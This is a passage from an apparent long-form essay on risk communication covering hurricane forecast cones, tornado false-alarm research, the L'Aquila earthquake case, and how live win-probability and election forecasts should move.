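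Lee County's review recommends telling the public in advance about the timing and thresholds that could lead to an evacuation order. This would make it harder for officials to ignore a threshold once the forecast reaches it. The review also found that residents had alarm fatigue because federal, state and local agencies had sent them several versions of the same message, not because of false alarms.

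### Why forecasters move the track gradually

Computer models still disagreed about Ian's path the day before landfall, according to News4JAX's *How accurate were Hurricane Ian's landfall forecasts* (2022). If forecasters followed every new model run, the official track could swing back and forth like a windscreen wiper. Towns might start evacuating, stop, and then have to start again. Forecasters therefore often move the track only part of the way towards the new result and wait to see whether the next run confirms it:

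new track = old track + k × (model's track − old track)

Here k is a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula illustrates the trade-off, though forecasters actually use their judgment. Suppose k is ½ and the models suddenly move the landfall 80 miles south. The official forecast moves 40 miles. If the models return to the old position six hours later, the forecast moves back 20 miles, for a total of 60 miles, compared with 160 miles for a forecast that followed the models.

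If the southward shift is real, the gradual forecast is 40 miles off at first, 20 miles off after six hours and 10 miles off after twelve. As Ian approached, a 30-mile error could determine whether a forecast showed a street staying dry or flooding fatally. Forecasters who revise gradually may also expect to move the track further in the same direction, in which case the published track is not their best estimate.

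For Hurricane Ian, the NHC's average error at 48 hours was 67 nautical miles. The main American model's was 87, so following it would have increased the error. A method that combines several models did better, at 55. Gradual revision could explain part of the gap between the NHC and this method, but the NHC does not attribute the gap to it, and it is easy to find a better method after the storm. The official forecasts were also consistently too far west. Lagging behind the evidence can cause this kind of bias, but so can an error shared by the models.

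Keeping the warnings stable while the forecast moves is one way to get steadiness with fewer drawbacks. Berg lists continuity with earlier watches and warnings among the factors forecasters consider. On September 26, when the track still pointed towards Tampa, the surge warning already extended from north of Tampa Bay to the southern tip of Florida, so Lee County was under a warning before the track shifted south. The warning was a false alarm north of Englewood, but the NHC defends it because a small shift in the other direction would have flooded that coast.

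### The 2026 redesign and the experimental cone

In May 2026, the NHC changed its standard map to show wind watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. Diagonal lines mark places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The NHC also removed the dotted section that confused many of Evans and colleagues' respondents, so the whole five-day cone is now white.

The inland warnings fill a gap. Hurricane Michael, for example, did billions of dollars of wind damage across Georgia in 2018. But the warnings cover only wind, so the new map would not have shown the flood risk from Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina in 2024.

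The NHC had tested the map for two seasons and adopted it based on users' feedback. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a survey experiment in which people in Florida and Georgia saw either a traditional cone or the new version, with Ian as the example. Those who saw the new version were better at identifying areas under a hurricane or tropical storm watch, but no better at identifying areas under a warning, which is more urgent. The new map also made no difference to how much risk people perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves.

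A good map should worry people in the danger area and reassure those far from it, so unchanged risk perception isn't necessarily a failure. But the inland warnings were meant to make people take inland danger more seriously, and the experiment gives no sign that this worked. Elizabeth Ray, the lead researcher, suggests pairing the cone with local information about what to expect and what to do.

The NHC is also trying out a different way to draw the cone itself, with the aim of containing the storm's centre 90% of the time. Larger circles would have been the simplest solution. If errors followed a normal distribution and were equally likely in every direction, the radius would have to grow by a factor of

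√(ln 10 / ln 3) ≈ 1.45

At 72 hours, this would increase the cone's radius from 95 to about 138 nautical miles. Many more people would be inside the cone year after year without being harmed, and might begin to ignore it.

Ellipses widen the cone less than circles would, because forecasters make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction, especially four or five days ahead. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains that the NHC measures the two kinds of error separately and bases each axis of the ellipse on the 90th percentile of one kind. Most of the extra area is therefore ahead of or behind the storm, which makes the cone longer but not much wider.

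If each half-axis equalled the 90th percentile of the error along it, and the two errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time. To reach 90%, the NHC would have to make the ellipses larger. The cone as a whole contains the storm's centre more often than any one ellipse does, because a storm that is only early or late usually stays inside the cone.

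The NHC published the experimental cone alongside the standard one during the 2026 season and invited comments until November 30. A 90% cone would make it less dangerous to assume that the storm's centre can't leave the cone. It would do little for people who assume that damage can't occur outside it, because it still leaves out the storm's size and surge.

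## Tornado false alarms and the L'Aquila earthquake

Florida officials delayed the evacuation before Hurricane Ian partly because they feared another false alarm. Tornado warnings are a better test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues far more of them than hurricane warnings, and about three in four are false alarms. The best-known case of false reassurance comes from L'Aquila, an Italian city where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009, six days after an official said on television that there was no danger.

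### Do false alarms cost lives?

A tornado warning is a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area before the warning expires. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used that variation to look for alarm fatigue in records of deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They used regression to separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other factors, such as a tornado's strength and how much notice people had.

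Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The ranges seem to reflect the different areas and periods that Simmons and Sutter used to calculate the ratio. A tornado that would otherwise kill 10 people would kill about 11 to 13. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't suggest that everyone ignored the warnings, as the villagers did in the fable of the shepherd boy. Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning, so some other feature of these places could explain part of the difference.

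Fewer false alarms usually mean less notice and more missed tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the effects on casualties roughly cancel out, so the Weather Service could not save lives by raising or lowering its threshold for warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later adopted "a higher threshold for warning" and that their skill had not changed in recent years. Simmons saw merit in fewer false alarms, though by his own earlier estimate the net benefit should be small.

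### What people believe about false alarms

Surveys come closer to measuring alarm fatigue because they ask people what they did. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports phone interviews with 804 people in 17 US counties, conducted within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

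Yet people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Once the analysis allowed for other factors, these ratings were not significantly linked to the county's actual ratio or to what people did. It is odd that false alarms would change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. Habit could explain this, but so could some other difference between the counties. Everyone in a county shares the same actual ratio, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different ratios. Only 11% of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part.

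Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, 87% to 88% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties were false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each point on a 100-point scale of perceived false alarms.

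The average answer on that scale was 39, less than half the actual ratio, and people's answers didn't correlate with the ratio in their own county. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the survey asked how frequent false alarms were, and someone who hears two tornado warnings a year could reasonably answer "not very" even if both were false. The Weather Service doesn't tell people afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, and people disagree about what the term means. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a forecast event that didn't happen as predicted, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and 7% described a siren test or a malfunction. Someone using the second definition might not count a warning about a storm that looked dangerous on radar but produced no tornado.

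The lack of an effect in the southeastern survey is weak evidence that none exists. The counties averaged only about 13 warnings each over five years, so chance could explain much of the variation in their false alarm ratios, which would hide a modest effect. Sheltering may also increase perceived false alarms, which would explain the positive link between them, since people who often shelter have more occasions to notice that nothing happened.

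Lim and colleagues found that respondents felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% thought a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44% also expected to be more critical of it. Among those who explained why they had not acted on an alert, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had doubted the alert's accuracy.

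*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports a similar result among 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, who were under a heavy-rain warning in 2023. Those who thought earlier warnings had often been false were not significantly less likely to protect themselves, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect.

Repeated malfunctions may do more damage than forecasts that happen not to come true. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, the evacuation alarm has gone off by mistake so often that people no longer leave. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up". A resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she admitted this was probably the wrong decision. A tornado warning usually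 comes with a storm people can see, but a faulty siren gives them no reason to think there was ever any danger.

### The road-salting experiment

Surveys can't fully separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each participant gets. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, did this with a task about icy roads. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

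The participants were 388 psychology students, 354 of whom were in the final analysis. Each managed the roads of an imaginary town for 60 winter nights. Every night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. Salting was worth its cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students also got advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the groups with advice also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

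It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The threshold determined how many of those nights the advice missed and how many false alarms it produced:

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
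| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

LeClerc measured compliance by how often people's decisions matched the advice, compared with the control group, who never saw it. A score of 1 means that the advice made no difference. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The cost of each decision depends on the probability of freezing, not on whether it froze, so lucky guesses don't count:

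| Threshold | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

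Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could regain compliance by warning less often, but in this study, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or cost. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability increased compliance and saved $59 a night, about 45% of the gap between the cost of the students' decisions and the best possible result of $920. Trust also rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

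Always following the advice at the 20% threshold would have produced the best result. No group came close, because the students kept overruling advice they didn't trust. Their reported trust was also a poor guide to their compliance. Among the groups that saw probabilities, reported trust was highest at the 40% threshold, where compliance was lowest.

The false-alarm ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but even at their "very low" rate, more than half of the warnings were wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat a system whose warnings are wrong one time in ten, or one as unreliable as tornado warnings in the southeastern United States.

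In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested a case with more reliable warnings. Their participants played 100 rounds of a game for money, in which they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The advice was to pay only when the loss was more than 75% likely. When paying was the better choice, people paid 62% of the time if they saw only the advice, 88% if they saw only the probability, and 82% if they saw both. People who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to pay, especially if they saw only the advice. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some players how they had worked out the advice, but this did little to make up for the missing probability.

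### Where probabilities help less

Adding a probability seems to help less, or even make decisions worse, when a small probability is enough to justify action. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile at any chance of freezing above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. They presumably saw a number like 20% and decided that it probably wouldn't freeze, which was true, but the risk was still high enough to make salting worthwhile.

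*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) found a similar pattern. People who saw probabilities trusted the warnings more and better understood how likely a tornado was. When the warning area included every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, seeing probabilities improved sheltering decisions where the chance was high but worsened them where it was low, with no overall gain. When the threshold was about 30%, seeing probabilities improved decisions overall.

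*The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) found, in an experiment with 347 participants, that traditional warnings produced a stronger intention to take protective action than maps with probabilities. This doesn't necessarily make traditional warnings better, because the maps reduced concern mainly in places farther from the worst danger. Participants also reported little fatigue after three simulated warnings, but that is too few to tell us much about fatigue in people who have heard warnings for years.

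Because these experiments assign people to groups at random, they are good evidence that the format of a warning can change decisions, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in an emergency. The students in the salting task made 60 similar decisions in one sitting, knew the exact cost of each, soon found out whether they had been right, and could lose only a few dollars. A family deciding whether to go to the basement at 2 a.m. may face such a choice twice a year, and has to consider frightened children, what the neighbours are doing and whether the basement is safe. The salting task is more like the work of an engineer who handles dozens of AI monitoring alerts a week, so the case for giving probabilities as well as advice is stronger for such engineers.

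### What the scientists said in L'Aquila, and what people heard

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, forming what seismologists call a swarm, a cluster in which no single earthquake stands out. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), residents felt many of the tremors, and schools evacuated their pupils. A local laboratory technician added to the alarm by predicting larger earthquakes from radon measurements. Radon is a gas that seeps from the ground. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and the commission found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

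On March 31, the day after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened the government's expert panel on major risks. The panel concluded there was no reason to call a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". Around this time, officials and seismologists also said that nobody could predict earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small.

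These statements were all accurate, but they left out whether the probability had risen, which residents also needed to know. A swarm can be a poor predictor of a large earthquake and still make one much more likely than usual.

In a television interview, however, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said that according to scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the reporter suggested that everyone could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. He gave the interview before the panel met, so he could not have been reporting its conclusion, but viewers had no easy way to know that.

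The theory about energy was wrong. The energy of an earthquake grows about 32-fold with each step in magnitude, so roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1 would release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. Earthquakes also tend to trigger others, so a swarm is a reason for slightly more concern.

The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6, a few hours after two more noticeable tremors. It injured at least 1,500 people, displaced more than 65,000 and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable. Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outside after a tremor. Relatives of some victims later testified that their families had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurances.

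In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk superficially and given residents misleading reassurance, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake. Many scientists abroad nonetheless protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis' sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

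The acquittals fit the record better, because the panel's written conclusion didn't promise safety. But the panel failed to protect that conclusion from being oversimplified. If it had published its own short statement that evening, noting that the risk was higher than usual, residents could have compared it with the interview.

Experts may also stay quiet about a small risk because they expect blame if nothing happens. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn others about unlikely but large-scale risks for this reason. The L'Aquila trial showed officials that they could also be blamed for reassuring the public. Someone who fears both kinds of blame may prefer to say nothing, which leaves the public with rumours and amateur predictions.

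### A hundred times higher and still below 1%

In *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2010) writes that short-term forecasts can sometimes give a probability 100 to 1,000 times the long-term probability. But the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which he chaired, notes that the probability of a large earthquake typically stays below 1% a day.

Both can be true because the starting probability is so low. Take an earthquake with a 10% chance of happening within 50 years, or about 18,262 days. If p is the chance on any one day, then

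(1 − p)^18,262 = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.0006%

or about 1 in 173,000. Multiplying this by 100 and by 1,000 gives the following:

| Level of risk | Chance within a day | Chance that it doesn't happen that day | Chance within a week, if the risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 in 173,000 | 99.9994% | 0.004% |
| 100 times higher | 1 in 1,730 | 99.94% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times higher | 1 in 173 | 99.4% | 4% |

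These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for L'Aquila. In the middle row, "a hundred times higher than usual" and "more than 99.9% likely not to happen tomorrow" describe the same risk. Someone who hears only one of these statements might leave town or go back to bed, depending on which one it is.

The first statement gives the relative risk, which compares the probability with its usual level. The second follows from the absolute risk, which is the probability itself. Doctors face the same choice. LeClerc cites estimates that about 1.25% of smokers and 0.22% of non-smokers get lung cancer. An absolute risk of 1.25% may not sound alarming, but smokers are almost six times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease. Medical research has found that relative figures prompt people to take precautions, sometimes when the absolute risk doesn't justify them. Readers who have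 both figures can see that the risk has changed and how much there is to worry about.

### Can people act on such small numbers?

The Civil Protection Department appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting after the earthquake. The commission was therefore not fully independent of the people whose conduct was in question, and its account of the weeks before the disaster covers the panel's meeting but not the television interview. Its main advice still departed from what had happened in L'Aquila. It recommended that the public have open access to short-term probabilities that are authoritative, scientific, consistent and timely. It also recommended that forecasters update these probabilities regularly and keep testing their models against what happens, and that governments decide in advance which probability leads to which alert level, based on costs and benefits.

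If officials publish a probability every day, they don't have to decide in the middle of a seismic swarm whether publishing one will cause panic, and residents can see how unusual the current figure is. Daily publication also helps prevent the "information vacuums" the commission warned about, because it gives residents a better source than a technician's radon readings.

The main objection is that nobody can do much with a probability of 1 in 1,730. This is largely right for evacuating a city. Suppose that evacuating the 65,000 people whom the earthquake displaced would have saved 300 lives on the night it struck. At a risk of 1 in 1,730, each night of evacuation would save an average of 0.17 lives. Officials would have to empty the city more than 1,700 times for each earthquake, and residents would stop leaving long before that. At 1 in 173, the average would be 1.7 lives a night, which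 makes the decision harder, but there would still be more than 170 false alarms for every earthquake.

Smaller precautions are worth taking at much lower probabilities. Keeping shoes and a torch by the bed takes almost no effort. A family in a fragile stone house might spend a few nights with relatives in a newer building, and a hospital could check its emergency generator. A precaution that costs 1/2,000 of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, which includes the probability in the middle row of the table. The commission also counts psychological preparedness as a benefit, though it is difficult to measure.

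The commission conceded that nobody had convincingly shown short-term forecasts add much protection beyond long-term measures such as strict building codes. L'Aquila supports the case for those measures. Italy's 2004 hazard map already placed the city in one of the country's most dangerous zones, and stronger buildings would have protected people whether or not they believed what they heard on television.

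Short-term forecasts are most clearly useful after a large earthquake, when damaging aftershocks are much more likely. Italian seismologists began producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as a scientific test on April 7, the day after the L'Aquila earthquake, and later checks showed the forecasts had tracked the aftershocks reliably. At the time, none of the six countries the commission reviewed had a regularly updated national forecasting system. Italy, New Zealand and the United States have since developed systems for issuing such forecasts.

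Another objection, from the experiments with salt and tornado warnings, is that people who see a low probability sometimes do less than they should. This is a reason to pair the number with advice. A bulletin for a town in the middle of a swarm might read: "The chance of a damaging earthquake in the next 24 hours is about 1 in 1,700. This is very low, but about 100 times higher than usual. You don't need to leave town. If you live in an old stone building that hasn't been reinforced, consider sleeping elsewhere this week. We will update this estimate at noon tomorrow." If the panel had had a tested model to supply the number, it could have written something similar in a few minutes on March 31.

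## Live win probabilities in sport and on election night

After the L'Aquila earthquake, an international commission recommended that forecasters publish short-term probabilities and keep updating them. Sports fans and voters already follow probabilities that change by the minute. In sport, researchers can test the estimates against thousands of finished games and learn how much a good estimate should move. Elections are much rarer, and live forecasts of them have confused many readers.

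### How a model turns a score into a probability

*Using random forests to estimate win probability before each play* (Lock and Nettleton, 2014) describes a model that estimates a team's chance of winning before every play in American football's National Football League (NFL). Lock and Nettleton trained it on 430,168 plays from the 2,928 games played from 2001 to 2011. For each play, the data described the situation and whether the team with the ball went on to win.

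The model has ten inputs, including the difference in score, the time left, the position of the ball and the bookmakers' point spread, a prediction of the winning margin made before the game. The spread tells the model how good the teams are. One input combines the score with the time:

adjusted score = lead ÷ √(seconds left + 1)

By this measure, a seven-point lead has a value of 0.16 with half an hour left and 0.90 with a minute left. Lock and Nettleton tried several powers of the time remaining and kept the square root because it gave the fewest wrong predictions for a season they had set aside.

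The method, a random forest, averages the estimates of 500 decision trees. To build each tree, the computer draws a random sample of the plays and picks two inputs at random. It splits the plays at the cut that best separates wins from losses, such as "leading by more than three points". It repeats this within each group, with newly chosen inputs, until the groups are small or contain only wins or only losses. A new play follows the cuts down each tree to a final group, and the tree's estimate is the share of plays in that group that led to a win. An estimate of 75% therefore means that teams in similar positions won about three times in four.

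In the first quarter, the point spread affected the estimates more than the score did. By the fourth quarter, the spread hardly mattered, much as strong evidence outweighs the starting estimate in Bayes' rule.

Lock and Nettleton tested the model on the 2012 season, which they had not used to train it. They grouped the plays by estimated probability, in steps of five percentage points, and compared each group's estimate with the share of games won. The correlation was 0.998, so the model was very well calibrated. They also measured the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better, and always estimating 50% would score 0.25. The model scored 0.201 in the first quarter and 0.107 in the fourth, which shows that even a well-calibrated model can't predict the winner with much accuracy early in a game.

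The training data contain less information than the number of plays suggests, because the 150 or so plays in a game all share one result. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (2024) measured this effect in a simplified simulation of football in which the true probabilities are known. A model trained on every play of 4,101 games was no more accurate than one trained on independent outcomes from half as many games.

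### Why one upset does not prove a forecast wrong

In Super Bowl LI (February 2017), the New England Patriots trailed the Atlanta Falcons by 25 points late in the third quarter but won. *iWinRNFL* (2017) lists the game among several comebacks that brought prediction models under "high scrutiny".

Suppose a model gave Atlanta a 99% chance of winning at that point. If the model is calibrated, teams it gives a 99% chance should lose one time in 100. If they never lost, the model would be underestimating them.

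One upset can refute only a forecast of 100%, but New England's win is still some evidence about the model. A rival model that gave Atlanta 95% rather than 99% gave New England five times the chance of winning, so by Bayes' rule the win multiplies the odds that the rival is the better model by five. That could be enough to decide between two untested models, but it would do little to reduce confidence in a model with a long record of calibrated estimates.

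A forecast near 50% is even harder to judge. Late in Super Bowl XLVII, when San Francisco seemed about to score against Baltimore, Lock and Nettleton's model gave San Francisco a 48% chance of winning. San Francisco lost nine plays later, but Lock and Nettleton point out that the 48% may still have been accurate.

### A sound estimate has no predictable change

If you expect an estimate to be higher tomorrow, on average, you already have a reason to raise it today. The central property of a sound estimate is therefore that

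expected next estimate = present estimate

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% risk of further harm from an AI incident, and its engineers will finish checking a server tomorrow. There is a one in four chance that they find something and raise the estimate to 56%. Otherwise, they will lower it to 8%. The average is ¼ × 56% + ¾ × 8% = 20%, so today's figure is right. If the average were 30%, the developer should publish 30% today instead of waiting for the engineers.

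The estimate in this example has a three-in-four chance of falling, but the property concerns the average change, and a large possible rise balances the likelier small fall. The property also holds for Sentinel's 14% estimate for a $15 billion cyberattack, which should roughly halve over six months without an attack. If the risk is constant, there is a 7.3% chance of an attack in that time, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 92.7% chance of no attack, which would lower it to 7.3%. The average is 7.3% × 100% + 92.7% × 7.3% = 14%, the same as the current estimate.

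Hurricane forecasters break this rule when they revise a track gradually to keep their forecasts steady. Companies have less excuse for breaking it when they keep publishing an old figure until a review finds more cases, even though they know it probably will.

We can also use this property to calculate how often a good model will seem badly wrong. One example is how often, in an even contest where the estimate moves without jumps, the eventual loser was at some point 90% likely to win.

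Let r be the chance that the first team ever reaches 90%. The team can win only if it reaches 90% at some point, and when it does, it wins nine times in ten. It wins half of all such contests, so 0.5 = r × 0.9, and r is about 55.6%. It loses a tenth of the contests in which it reaches 90%, which is about 5.6% of all contests. The same is true of the other team, so in about 11.1% of contests, or one in nine, the losing side was once a 90% favourite, even though every estimate was correct.

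For any high level q, the general formula is

share of contests in which the loser once reached q = (1 − q) ÷ q

The starting odds cancel out, so the result also holds for uneven contests, as long as neither side starts above q. In real football, a touchdown can move a team straight from 85% to 95%. Teams that jump past 90% in this way go on to lose slightly less often than teams that reach exactly 90%, so 11% becomes an upper limit.

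*nflWAR* (2018) presents another well-calibrated model and uses as an example a playoff game that Kansas City led 21–3 at half-time. Kansas City's chance of winning reached about 95%, but it lost 22–21. By the formula, a team should lose after reaching at least a 95% chance of winning in up to 5.3% of all games, or as many as 14 of the roughly 266 games in a season. Viewers remember those losses more than the games in which a 95% favourite won.

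By the same reasoning, a risk estimate that starts at 20% in an AI incident would reach 50% up to 40% of the time, and half of those incidents would end without harm. A developer that always starts at 20% and never makes a mistake could therefore announce a 50% risk of harm, and then see no harm occur, in as many as one incident in five.

### How much an estimate should move

Over many cases, how much estimates move in total can show whether people react too strongly to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. A rise from 20% to 80% counts as 0.6² = 0.36 if it happens in one step, but only 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 if it happens in six steps of ten points.

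One of their examples is the chance that two tosses of a coin both come up heads, which starts at 25%:

| Tosses | Estimate after each toss | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

The average equals 0.25 × 0.75, and this is no coincidence. If p is the first estimate and the series continues until the outcome is known, sound estimates satisfy

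average total movement = p(1 − p)

To see why, we can treat p(1 − p) as a measure of uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and zero once the outcome is certain. Because the expected next estimate equals the present one, the average squared change at each step equals the average of (new estimate)² minus (old estimate)², which is also the average fall in p(1 − p). Over the whole series, uncertainty falls from its starting value of p(1 − p) to zero, so the squared changes must add up to that starting value on average.

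For incidents that start at 20%, the average should be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whether the news arrives all at once or in a hundred pieces. An average well above 0.16 suggests that the forecasters overreact to news or forget how rare the harm was to begin with. An average well below it suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of estimates. More than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved their estimates about 20% too much. People who moved their estimates a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. Estimates from a computer model of baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

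A poor forecaster can pass the test. Someone who said 20% at the start of every incident and never changed it would pass if harm followed in 20% of cases, because the final jump to 0% or 100% would supply exactly the right amount of movement on average. Opposite errors can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Responders who grew alarmed at every odd log entry and then played down a confirmed break-in could score close to the correct average.

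### Why the test needs many incidents

Movement in a single incident can total well above or below the average by chance, just as two heads in the coin example produced five times as much movement as two tails. Augenblick and Rabin show that only extreme movement in one series is strong evidence against the forecaster. Their formula implies that a series starting at 20% would need total movement of about 2.2, almost 14 times the average, before sound forecasting could be ruled out with 95% confidence. That would take about six swings between 20% and 80%. Too little movement in a single series proves nothing, because a sound forecaster's estimate can also move little when the risk fades away.

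Augenblick and Rabin recommend combining enough cases for a total movement of at least 3. That means about 19 incidents if each risk estimate starts at 20%, or about 300 if each starts at 1%.

A check for overreaction must also include the alerts whose estimates barely moved. If the invented alert for which investigators published 1%, 9%, 50% and 9% then proved harmless, its total movement would be 0.35, which is 35 times the expected 0.0099. Each step followed from Bayes' rule, but judged alone the series would look like wild overreaction, since fewer than 3% of sound series that start at 1% could move that much. Of 10,000 such alerts, about 50 would produce both of the suspicious clues and reach 50%. Outsiders would hear about those 50 but not about the thousands that stayed near 1%.

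A developer that handles dozens of alerts a week could record every estimate and run the test on its own record within a few months. The public can't do this because companies announce only a handful of incidents.

### The New York Times needle

On the night of the 2016 US presidential election, the New York Times displayed its live forecast as a needle on a dial. The newspaper's model had given Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning before the count, but by the end of the night the needle showed Donald Trump's chance at more than 95%. *Forecasting the midterms* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018) reports that shocked social media users turned the needle into a symbol of all the predictions that had seemed to promise a comfortable Clinton victory.

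This was partly unfair. The forecasts that reassured Clinton's supporters were made before the count, and the needle's live model corrected them. It favoured Trump hours before news organisations declared him the winner.

The Times's 85% forecast for Clinton wasn't clearly wrong either. An event with a 15% chance is about as surprising as rolling a one on a die. The result was harder to reconcile with HuffPost's forecast of 1.7% for Trump or the Princeton Election Consortium's 99% for Clinton. FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site founded by Nate Silver, had given Trump 28.6%. That is 17 times HuffPost's figure but only about twice the Times's, so this one election was fairly strong evidence against HuffPost's model and very weak evidence against the Times's.

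More elections would help, but *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper by the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to evaluate the forecasts. The NFL produces 266 results in a season, and the United States would need more than a thousand years to hold that many presidential elections.

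The needle's other problem was its constant movement. The designers had added random jitter to show the forecast's uncertainty, and the jitter's range shrank as the count went on. Many people watching at home mistook each twitch for news about the votes.

The needle's constant jitter was a poor way to show uncertainty, because movement on a live display normally means that something has happened. Suppose a needle at 50% jumps every second to a random point up to five percentage points on either side. In two and a half minutes, it would show about 0.25 of movement, as much as a sound estimate starting at 50% should show over the whole night. The jitter is also predictable, since a needle that has just jumped to the right will on average move back. The designers argued that a motionless needle would look more certain than the forecast was, and readers do tend to treat a precise number as a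 precise prediction. A shaded band on the dial could show the same range without suggesting that anything had happened.

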